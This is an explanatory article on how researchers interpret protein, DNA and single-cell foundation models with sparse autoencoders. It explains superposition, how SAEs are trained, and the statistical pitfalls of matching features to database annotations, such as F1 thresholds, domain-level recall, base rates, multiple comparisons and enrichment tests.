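# Interpreting Genomics and Biology Foundation Models: When Learned Features Match Known Biology and When They Do Not

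## Biological sequence models and sparse autoencoders

Biological foundation models are large neural networks that researchers train on unlabelled biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and then reuse for many tasks, from predicting a protein's shape to judging whether a mutation causes disease. The training data doesn't label genes or enzymes, but the networks predict well enough that they must have learned something like these concepts. To find out what they learned and how they represent it, researchers often train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the first network's internal values into thousands of separate features. They then compare these features with databases of known biology. Some features closely match a known kind of site or gene. Many match nothing on record, and it is hard to tell whether such a feature reflects unrecorded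 biology, a by-product of how the network makes its predictions, or an artefact of the SAE.

### DNA, genes and proteins

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, written A, C, G and T. A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, about three billion bases in a human and a few million in a typical bacterium. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a closely related molecule. Some RNA copies do a job themselves, but most genes carry instructions for a protein. In those instructions, each group of three bases, called a codon, stands for one building block of the protein or for "stop".

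In animals, plants and fungi, a gene's instructions are usually split into pieces called exons, separated by stretches called introns that do not belong in the final message. The cell copies the whole gene, cuts the introns out of the copy and joins the exons together, a process called splicing. Splicing is rare in bacteria.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and each position in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a shape, partly made of standard pieces such as helices and flat strands, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. A motif is a short pattern that recurs in many sequences because it does a particular job. For example, the Nudix box holds a metal ion in a family of enzymes. DNA also has motifs, chiefly the short sites that bind transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. A domain is a larger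 unit of a protein, often a hundred residues or more, that folds largely on its own and appears in otherwise different proteins. One of the smallest is the zinc finger, which folds around a zinc ion and often binds DNA.

Almost all the cells in a body carry the same DNA but differ in which genes they use. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in one cell, and these counts are the other kind of data that biologists train foundation models on.

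### Two training tasks

Nearly all the models learn from one of two exercises. In the first, the training program hides some letters of a sequence and the network must fill them in from the letters on both sides. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, training lowers

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(s_i \mid \text{the letters not in } M),$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to the letters that were really there. In the second exercise the network reads from one end and predicts each next letter from those before it, so that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its steps, $p(s) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$. Neither exercise needs labels, because the sequence contains the answers.

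Both training objectives reward a network for learning the patterns that evolution leaves in sequences. When a mutation breaks something important, its carriers leave fewer descendants, so surviving sequences mostly have the same letter at that position. Where nothing depends on the letter, mutations accumulate and the sequences diverge. A network therefore predicts a hidden letter better if its weights reflect which positions rarely change and which change together. When two residues touch in the folded protein, for example, a change in one often accompanies a compensating change in the other, so each helps to predict the other.

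In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues tested a DNA model trained without gene annotations. They changed single letters around the start of thousands of genes and recorded how the model's probability for the sequence shifted. It shifted sharply for changes inside the start codon. Beyond the start codon, the effect followed a pattern that repeated every three bases and was weakest at the last base of each codon, where a change often leaves the amino acid the same.

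Researchers disagree about how much biology this amounts to. The core hypothesis of Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, is that a model trained on the sequences of all life internalises the rules by which proteins fold and function. In *InterPLM*, an early application of SAEs to a protein model, Simon and Zou (2024) point to evidence that such models mainly store the coupled patterns just described and have not learned the physics that produced them. The second view is more cautious, and it is enough to explain why features should match motifs and domains, since those are the patterns that evolution has conserved.

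The table gives the main models. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that training sets.

| Model | Input | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Protein, one amino acid at a time | Fill in masked letters | 8 million to 15 billion |
| ESMC | Protein, one amino acid at a time | Fill in masked letters | 300 million, 600 million or 6 billion |
| Evo 2 | DNA, single bases, up to a million at once | Predict the next letter | 7 or 40 billion |
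| Nucleotide Transformer | DNA in chunks of six bases | Fill in masked chunks | 50 million to 2.5 billion |
| HyenaDNA | DNA, single bases, up to a million at once | Predict the next letter | Under 10 million |
| Geneformer | One cell's genes, ranked by activity | Fill in masked genes | About 10 million at first, later over 300 million |
| scGPT | One cell's genes, each with its activity level | Fill in masked activity levels | About 50 million |

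The models' training data varies as much as their size. Biohub's ESMC was trained on proteins from three large collections. Much of this data comes from DNA that researchers recovered from soil, water and other environments without growing the organisms. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion bases from all domains of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). HyenaDNA was trained only on the human genome.

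The form of the input affects how precisely we can locate where a feature fires. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* fed the same stretches of about 10,000 bases to a Nucleotide Transformer in six-base chunks and to Evo 2 base by base. Six-base chunks are too coarse to pinpoint an exon boundary, which falls between two particular bases. The evolutionary argument applies only indirectly to the single-cell models, which can learn from a cell's counts which genes tend to be active together.

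### Superposition

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input. The smallest ESM-2 has six layers, each of which computes 320 numbers per residue. Each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to interpret a network by finding what makes each neuron respond mostly fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the typical problem in language models, where a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names.

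The standard explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A network may need to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. It can still store them all by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Because the directions overlap, a property that is present makes others look faintly present. This interference stays low as long as each property is rare.

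Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more properties than it has dimensions, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

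Features stored in superposition can be recovered when only a few are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours stored as two numbers. Let red be $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Dark red, with one third of full red alone, is stored as $(\tfrac13, 0)$. Salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, is also stored as $(\tfrac13, 0)$, so the two colours are indistinguishable. But if at most two of the three primaries ever occur together, salmon is impossible and the colour must be dark red. The paper also proves that with $d$ neurons and well-spread directions, one can always recover which features are present as long as the number present is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

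### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to work backwards to the directions. An SAE does so by learning to copy activations through a middle layer that is much wider than the activation but mostly zero. Writing $x$ for the activation vector,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, using ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_d$. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that changes from position to position. A feature "fires" where its strength is above zero. Simon and Zou used this method to expand the 320 neurons of each ESM-2 layer into 10,240 features.

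Training adjusts the weights to lower

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, so using a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

A small example, with invented names and numbers, shows the bargain. Let activations have three numbers and the dictionary four features: "cysteine" (an amino acid) with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, "zinc finger" with $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, "helix" with $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and "glycine" (another amino acid) with $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. At a cysteine inside a zinc finger the model computes $x = (2, 0.7, 0.8)$. Let the encoder multiply $x$ by the same four directions, with no biases. The strengths come out as 2 for cysteine, 1.06 for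 zinc finger, 0.08 for helix and −0.64 for glycine, which ReLU sets to zero. Adding up the remaining three gives

$$2\,(1,0,0) + 1.06\,(0,0.6,0.8) + 0.08\,(0,0.8,-0.6) = (2, 0.7, 0.8),$$

a perfect copy. Without helix the copy is $(2, 0.636, 0.848)$, with a squared error of 0.0064. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the three-feature version costs $0.2 \times 3.14 = 0.628$ and the two-feature version $0.0064 + 0.2 \times 3.06 = 0.618$. The slightly worse copy wins, and the description of this residue becomes "cysteine, in a zinc finger".

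The penalty also makes training push every strength below its proper value. Lowering the cysteine strength from 2 to 1.9, for example, adds 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of language models, uses the TopK variant to avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each position, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the copying error with no penalty. With $k = 2$, it keeps the example's strengths of 2 and 1.06 without shrinking them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to models as large as GPT-4.

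TopK keeps the same number of features at every position, regardless of how much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) loosened this by pooling a batch of $B$ positions and keeping the $Bk$ largest strengths in the pool. If the zinc-finger residue shares a batch with a residue whose strengths are 3, 0.05, 0 and 0, then with $k = 2$ the pool keeps four values, three from the zinc-finger residue and one from the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains that a fixed threshold replaces the pooling after training, so that a feature's strength does not depend on what else is in the batch. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked with Evo 2's developers, reports in *Interpreting Evo 2* that BatchTopK gave a lower training loss than the ReLU version and features that looked equally crisp.

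Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and this choice affects which features it learns. According to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a large one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub offers dictionaries from 8,192 to 131,072 features for the same layer of the same model. Any feature count therefore describes a particular SAE rather than the protein model itself.

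To check that the copy $\hat{x}$ preserves the information the model needs, researchers substitute it for $x$ and let the model finish its prediction. "Loss recovered" is 100% if the model predicts as well as before and 0% if it does no better than with the layer blanked out. Simon and Zou's six SAEs scored between 98.4% and 100%. These scores suggest that the copies are good, but the features may still be uninterpretable, because the SAE's training loss doesn't measure interpretability. Gujral, who has applied SAEs to protein models, told MIT News that interpretability tends to result when one pushes hard enough for sparsity. This is an empirical regularity, so researchers have to check it for each model.

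### The databases

The check compares features with concepts, two terms that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Position*. A feature is a number that the SAE computes, while a concept is a category that people have defined, such as "zinc finger". An annotation is a database entry that assigns a stretch of sequence, or a gene, to a concept. A feature matches a concept when the two agree closely enough by some stated measure.

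For proteins, the usual reference is Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that expert curators have reviewed, largely by reading the literature. It marks active sites, binding sites, chemical modifications, motifs and domains, often at the level of single residues. It covers over half a million proteins, well under 1% of those in UniProt. Pfam is broader and more automated. Its curators align a few trusted members of a protein family, build a statistical profile from the alignment, and use software to search for matches in other sequences. Roughly a quarter of known protein sequences match no Pfam family. InterPro, at the European Bioinformatics Institute, merges Pfam with about a dozen similar collections.

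For DNA, RefSeq, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, records where genes, exons and introns lie. Staff review the entries for humans and a few other well-studied species, and software annotates most other genomes. JASPAR holds the binding patterns of transcription factors, which an academic group compiles from published experiments, but it has no pattern for a large share of human transcription factors. The Gene Ontology, maintained by an international consortium, is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Curators assign its terms to genes based on published papers, and software assigns many more based on similarity to other genes. Heavily studied genes have many more terms than obscure ones.

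In all of these, a missing label can mean that the thing is absent or that nobody has looked for it. Simon and Zou found a protein in which a feature activated strongly on what resembled a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot had no such label, but InterPro did. A subtler weakness is that curators build Pfam's profiles from conserved sequence, which the models also learn from, so when a feature matches a Pfam family, both reflect the same evolutionary record. Annotations based on laboratory experiments provide more independent evidence.

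### Attention maps and probes

Researchers looked inside these models well before they had SAEs. Many of the models are transformers, networks in which each position draws on the others with varying weights, and a map of these attention weights shows which positions the model connects. Simon and Zou recount that such maps revealed binding pockets in protein models, as well as residues that touch in the folded protein. The other early tool was the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the activations. Probes recovered helices and strands from protein models, and Brixi and colleagues trained one on Evo 2 to tell exons from the rest of the genome. A probe can detect only the property it was trained to predict. It also needs labelled examples for training, whereas an SAE needs them only after it has learned its features.

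A probe may well remain the better tool for a concept that someone can name in advance. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers on SAE features did no better than classifiers on the raw activations. They find this unsurprising, since SAE features are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information than they do. They claim instead that SAEs can list concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Their evidence comes from language models, but researchers hope to use SAEs the same way in biology. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe this as studying the model to study the biology.

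### Why interpretability researchers work on biology

Interpretability research on text models has long relied on weak evidence. A researcher reads the passages that activate a feature, thinks of a description, and judges whether it fits. Simon and Zou mention chess and Othello as one alternative, because the board state gives a correct answer to check a feature against at every position. Protein databases provide labels that serve the same purpose on a much larger scale. Biologists made these labels for their own purposes, mostly before the models existed, so nobody chose them to fit a feature.

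Feature descriptions are also harder to check in biology than in language models, where researchers hardly notice how much they rely on being able to read the text. If a feature fires on scientific citations, any reader can see that, and can tell when a proposed description is wrong. Goodfire remarks that DNA is a code that even experts struggle to read directly. Given forty stretches of A, C, G and T on which a feature fires, a geneticist usually cannot say what they have in common without looking them up. Elhage and colleagues had a related reason for declining to define features as things that humans understand, which was that a protein model might pick up an important chemical structure that nobody recognises at first. With raw sequence, researchers have to use a database where they would use intuition for text, and if the database has no entry, a wrong description of a feature can look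 just as plausible as a right one.

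## What counts as a match between a feature and an annotation

Whether a feature matches a concept depends partly on the definition of a match. Researchers must decide how strongly a feature has to activate to count as on, whether to count single residues or whole domains, which data to test on, and what score counts as a match. Papers differ on all of these choices, and the choices can change the result a great deal. For example, one ESM-2 feature scores 0.02 under one reasonable rule and 1.0 under another.

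### Precision, recall and F1

A feature has a strength at each position, while an annotation only says yes or no. The usual first step is to pick a threshold and count the feature as on wherever its strength exceeds it. A position where the feature is on is a true positive (TP) if the concept's annotation covers it and a false positive (FP) if not. An annotated position where the feature is off is a false negative (FN). Two fractions describe the agreement:

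$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firing that lands inside the concept. Recall is the share of the concept on which the feature fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A feature with precision 1.0 and recall 0.01 has an F1 of 0.02, although the ordinary average is about 0.5. F1 also leaves out positions where the feature is off and there is no annotation. If these counted, a feature that never fired would score highly for any rare concept, because it would match the labels at almost every position.

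Simon and Zou count a match when F1 exceeds 0.5. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same threshold when they applied SAEs to a much larger version of ESM-2. This threshold is fairly lenient, because a feature with perfect recall passes once its precision exceeds one third, so almost two thirds of its firing can lie outside the concept. If a concept covers more than a third of all positions, even a feature that fires everywhere will match it. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of Evo 2, reports that 26 of its 55 concept tests exceeded an F1 of 0.7. At perfect recall, that requires a precision of at least 0.54.

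### Counting domains instead of residues

Features are often much narrower than the concepts in a database. Simon and Zou's example is a feature that fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In their test set it fired in all 45 of these proteins and nowhere outside the annotated domain, so its precision was 1.0. But the domain is hundreds of residues long and the feature fires on two of them, so its recall was 0.011. Then

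$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02,$$

which is nowhere near a match, although the feature is a perfect detector of the domain.

Simon and Zou's solution is to keep counting precision per residue but to count recall per domain:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{domain}} = \frac{\text{annotated domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all annotated domains}}.$$

The recombinase feature fires in every domain, so its recall and F1 both become 1.0. Goodfire also used this domain-level F1 for Evo 2.

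The change removes the penalty for being more specific than the database, but it also makes a match less informative. A feature that fires on an entire domain gets the same score as one that fires on a single residue of it, whichever residue that is. A match to the tyrosine recombinase domain therefore means that the feature fires at positions inside such domains, but not necessarily that it represents the domain as a whole or that the model has anything like a single "recombinase" variable.

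A feature is also more likely to match a concept by chance when the concept is common. Suppose that helices cover 35% of residues, in stretches of ten, and that a feature fires on a random 30% of residues. Its precision is 0.35 and its recall per residue is 0.30, for an F1 of 0.32. But it fires on at least one residue in 97% of the helices, so its domain-level F1 is 0.51, and it counts as a match for "helix" even though it fires at random. With rarer concepts, a random feature's precision is too low for this to happen.

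The new rule helps long annotations most. It doesn't help annotations one residue long, such as many active sites, because the two kinds of recall are identical for them. This may partly explain why one of Parsan and colleagues' SAEs had matching features for 76% of domain concepts but only 14% of motif concepts. Motifs could also be harder for the model, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

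A label can be too narrow even when it appears to have high precision. Simon and Zou found three similar features that all matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One fired almost only on these receptors and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611, and both fired on barrel-shaped proteins in general. If the lowest-scoring feature had perfect recall, its precision would be 0.44, so more than half of its firing would be outside the concept it was matched to. "Beta barrel" would be a better name for it, but features can only get names from the list of concepts.

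### Choosing the threshold

Simon and Zou first rescaled each feature so that its highest strength across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1. They then tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for each pair of feature and concept, and kept the one with the highest F1. *ProtSAE* (2025), also on protein models, searches eight thresholds per concept. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, labelled transcription factor binding sites base by base. They used a single threshold of 0.15 for the DNA model HyenaDNA, so each feature had fewer chances to match an annotation.

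Searching over thresholds is useful because some features may be reliable only when they fire strongly, which a fixed low threshold would hide. But a match found at a high threshold holds only for strong firing. For example, a feature might exceed 0.8 only in kinases, a large family of enzymes, while 95% of its firing is weaker and spread over unrelated proteins. At a threshold of 0.8, its precision is 1.0 and it would be listed as a kinase feature. The SAE still uses the weaker firing to reconstruct the model's activations, so the label leaves out most of what the feature does. It would help if papers reported the chosen threshold next to each F1.

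### Rare concepts

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Let $s$ be the share of annotated positions on which the feature fires (its sensitivity, which is the same as recall per residue), $q$ the share of other positions on which it fires, and $b$ the share of all positions that the concept covers, called the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + q\,(1-b)}.$$

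The same feature's precision can change with how common the concept is in the test set. For example, a feature might have 90% sensitivity and fire on 1% of positions outside the concept. On a balanced test set, where half the positions are inside the concept, its precision is $0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01)$, or about 99%. If the concept covers only 0.1% of 100,000 positions, the feature fires on 90 of the 100 annotated positions and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of its 1,089 firings are then correct, so its precision is about 8%.

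Base rates in real proteins are often low. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cites background rates of 4.8% for binding sites and 0.8% for sites that cells modify chemically. The same hypothetical feature would have the following precision and recall, both counted per residue.

| Share of positions the concept covers | Precision | F1 |
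|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 99% | 0.94 |
| 4.8% (binding sites) | 82% | 0.86 |
| 0.8% (modification sites) | 42% | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 |

Simon and Zou calculated precision over all the residues of the proteins they sampled, so their scores already reflect the base rates in Swiss-Prot. Those rates may differ elsewhere because Swiss-Prot over-represents well-studied proteins. A feature could easily be less precise on proteins from soil bacteria that nobody has grown in a lab.

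Missing annotations lower precision too, because a correct firing on an unlabelled site counts as a false positive. If curators had labelled only half of the real instances of a concept, a perfect feature would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), which trained a general-purpose chat model to fold proteins and then labelled SAE features from inside it, calls its label scores lower bounds for this reason. This reasoning holds for missing labels, but choosing the best of many scores biases the scores upward.

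### Millions of comparisons

The most direct way to find matches is to score every feature against every concept. Simon and Zou had 10,240 features and 433 concepts for one layer of ESM-2, which makes about 4.4 million pairs, or 22 million scores when each pair is scored at all five thresholds. Lu and colleagues had 16,384 features and more than 9,000 concepts, or about 152 million pairs.

With so many pairs, some will match by chance. If one pair in 10,000 scored above an F1 of 0.5 by chance alone, about 440 of the 4.4 million pairs would be accidental matches, and their scores would not distinguish them from real ones. Small concepts are the most likely source, because a feature needs only a few chance hits to cover most of their domains. Simon and Zou kept only concepts with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues in their validation data.

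The remedy is to retest the selected pairs on data that wasn't used to select them. Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins into a validation half and a test half, and counted only pairs that scored above 0.5 in both. In the imaginary case, each of the 440 accidental matches would again have a one-in-10,000 chance of passing, so we would expect 0.04 of them to survive. The highest of 10,240 scores for a concept is probably also inflated a little by luck, so Simon and Zou picked the best feature for each concept on the validation half and reported its score on the test half.

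For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot on part of the validation half. The held-out half keeps this selection from creating accidental matches. But the published numbers describe the best of the 20 SAEs at matching Swiss-Prot, and a typical one would presumably score lower.

If proteins from the same family appear in both the validation and test halves, a coincidental match that holds throughout that family will pass both. Simon and Zou sampled their proteins at random, which doesn't keep relatives apart. Lu and colleagues report that a probe on ESM-2 found active-site residues with a score of 0.873, where 1 is perfect, on one split of a benchmark. When the test proteins came from families that were absent from the training data, the score was 0.154. An SAE feature doesn't learn from the labels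 as a probe does, so its score should drop less. Still, scores on unseen families would be stronger evidence that a feature represents "active site" and not a few familiar kinds of enzyme.

Another safeguard is to run the whole search on an untrained SAE dictionary, which cannot have learned any biology. Lu and colleagues labeled a feature only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under this rule, 1.1% of the untrained dictionary's own features still received a label, which is a useful estimate of how often the procedure labels features that have learned no biology.

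### Starting from the concept

Brixi and colleagues also searched Evo 2's features in the opposite direction. Their contrastive feature search begins with a concept, such as the parts of DNA that code for protein, and looks for features that fire more inside it than outside. They run the model and the SAE over a long stretch of annotated DNA and average each feature's strength over the coding bases and over the rest. For each feature $i$ they compute

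$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{inside}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{outside}},$$

and they take the few features with the largest differences as candidates. The Evo 2 SAE has 32,768 features, so this reduces the problem to perhaps ten that a person can look at. The candidates still need an F1 score afterwards.

Some invented numbers for a stretch of bacterial DNA show why they subtract, and what the subtraction misses.

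| Feature fires on | Mean strength inside genes | Mean strength outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bacterial DNA | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Coding sequence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| DNA rich in G and C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Start codons only | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |

Ranking features by their strength inside genes would put the bacterial feature first, even though it doesn't indicate where genes are. Subtraction removes that feature but keeps the G-and-C feature, because coding DNA tends to contain more of these two bases. A list of candidates can therefore include features that respond to something correlated with the concept.

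Contrastive search and domain-level F1 give different results for the start-codon feature. The feature fires at strength 5 on three bases per thousand and never outside a gene, so its average activation is tiny and contrastive search ranks it last among the real candidates. Under domain-level F1 it would score 1.0 for "gene", because it fires once in each gene. Contrastive search favours broad features, so it would probably also miss the tyrosine recombinase detector.

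A search that starts from a concept can show whether the SAE has any feature for it, and whether one feature or several represent it. It can't show what fraction of the dictionary is interpretable, because it examines only the features that the chosen concepts lead to.

### Enrichment tests on gene sets

Single-cell models need a different procedure because their inputs contain no residues or domains for a feature to overlap with. Researchers instead compare features with gene sets, such as all the genes that the Gene Ontology links to cell division. A feature matches a set if the genes that activate it most strongly include more members of that set than expected by chance.

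Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, took the 20 genes on which each feature fired most strongly on average, and compared them with gene sets from five databases using Fisher's exact test. If there are $N$ genes in the background, $K$ of them in the set, and $n$ in the feature's list, the probability of finding $x$ or more set members in the list by chance is

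$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j \ge x} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If 200 of the 20,000 background genes belong to a set, a random list of 20 genes contains 0.2 members of that set on average. About one in a thousand such lists contains three or more.

That probability depends heavily on the background. A feature can only fire on genes that are active in the cells the model is shown. Suppose only 5,000 genes are active and 150 of them belong to the set. A random list of 20 genes then contains 0.6 members of the set on average, and about one list in 50 contains three or more. The same 20 genes are therefore twenty times weaker evidence. Kendiukhov does not name the background when he describes the test, so it is hard to know how much this affects his results.

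Each feature is tested against thousands of gene sets, so the selection problem arises again. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the probability is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts every result up to that rank. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should be false. With 1,000 tests, a probability of 0.001 meets the threshold only at rank 20 or later.

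The 5% applies to pairs of a feature and a gene set, but the headline figure is a number of features, and a feature needs only one accepted term to count as annotated. For Geneformer, Kendiukhov reports 336,067 pairs across 43,241 annotated features, or nearly eight per feature. Five per cent of the pairs is about 16,800. In the worst case, each false pair would be the only one for its feature, and more than a third of the annotated features would be annotated by accident. The real number is probably far lower, but the 5% doesn't guarantee that.

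Enrichment is also a much weaker kind of agreement than a high F1. In the example above, three of the list's 20 genes belong to a set of 200, so precision is 0.15, recall is 0.015, and F1 is 0.03. An enrichment test requires only more overlap than expected by chance. So a single-cell model in which 50% of features are "annotated" isn't necessarily easier to interpret than a protein model in which 20% of features "match".

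### Descriptions written by language models

The three procedures above can only find concepts already on a list. A language model can also describe concepts that aren't on one, and researchers can test its descriptions by using them to make predictions.

Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude a table of about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, including some with none. The table listed each protein's Swiss-Prot record, the feature's highest activation in that protein and the residues where it activated. They then gave Claude the description it had written and the records of other proteins, without the activations, and had it predict the feature's highest activation in each. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. For a feature that activates on the Nudix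 box, the correlation was 0.98.

A correlation of 0.72 means the predictions account for about half of the variation ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$), and half of the features did worse. More importantly, the test doesn't check where in a protein the feature fires. If a description says "glycines next to the sugar-binding site of glycosyltransferases", Claude can predict well by recognising glycosyltransferases from their records, even if the part about glycines is wrong.

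Strongly activated proteins were also far more common in the sample than in the whole database, because Simon and Zou picked proteins from every level of activation. As with the balanced test set, a description can do well here and still produce mostly false alarms on random proteins. They also left out features with too few strongly activated proteins, so the median doesn't cover the rarest features.

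How well Claude predicted a feature was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot concepts (a correlation of 0.11). Simon and Zou conclude that a description can capture a feature even if the database has no category for it. However, the predictions were less accurate for a feature that fires on the hexapeptide beta helix, an unannotated structural motif. This motif appears in proteins with many different functions, and their records contain few clues to its presence.

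Newer language models have made it easy to generate descriptions of features. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE for Biohub's ESMC, labeling 2,984 as ligand-binding sites and 1,189 as catalytic. But a language model will produce a plausible description of nearly any list of proteins, so having a description for every feature does not mean the match rate is 100%. The evidence for a match is how well each description predicts the feature's activations on new proteins.

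### Match rate and concept coverage

Papers summarise their matches in two ways that are easy to confuse. The match rate is the share of features that match at least one concept. Concept coverage is the share of tested concepts that have at least one matching feature.

Suppose two SAEs, A and B, each have 10,000 features and are compared with the same list of 400 concepts. In A, 4,000 features match, but they cover only 20 concepts, all large protein families, so its match rate is 40% and its coverage is 5%. In B, only 300 features match, but each matches a different concept, so its match rate is 3% and its coverage is 75%. A researcher who opens a random feature is more likely to find a label in A, but one looking for a particular concept is much more likely to find a matching feature in B.

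Lu and colleagues found a real case of this. They compared an SAE trained on the ESMC activations that their chat model receives with SAEs trained on the internal values that the chat model reads when it answers questions about a protein. They took these internal values from the chat model before and after training it to predict Gene Ontology terms. The last three columns give the number of concepts that have their own feature.

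| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC activations | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Chat model, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| Chat model, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

ESMC has the highest match rate and the lowest coverage in every category. Lu and colleagues explain that most of its labelled features detect protein families, which means that many features have the same general kind of label and few correspond to a specific site.

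Counts of matching pairs differ from counts of matched features or concepts, because one feature can match several concepts and one concept can match several features. Parsan and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on the smallest ESM-2. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups so that the early, smaller groups have to learn broad patterns. The TopK SAE produced 844 matching pairs and the Matryoshka SAE produced 287, but the numbers of concepts they covered were much closer, at 95 and 72 of 476.

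The match rate and coverage both depend on the list of concepts. Adding concepts without changing the matching rule can raise the match rate but not lower it, because each feature has more chances to match. Coverage may well fall if the new concepts are obscure. Lu and colleagues' list was about twenty times as long as Simon and Zou's and included whole-protein labels such as enzyme classes, so a higher match rate in one of these papers would not by itself mean that its model was more interpretable.

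## Protein models: which features match known motifs, sites and domains

Much of the evidence on protein features comes from one very small model, the 8-million-parameter ESM-2. Simon and Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of its six layers, using 5 million proteins sampled at random from a collection used to train ESM-2. They scored every feature against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, using domain-level F1 with a threshold of 0.5. In the best layer, they report 2,548 features that matched 143 concepts, compared with 46 neurons that matched 15.

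### Features compared with neurons

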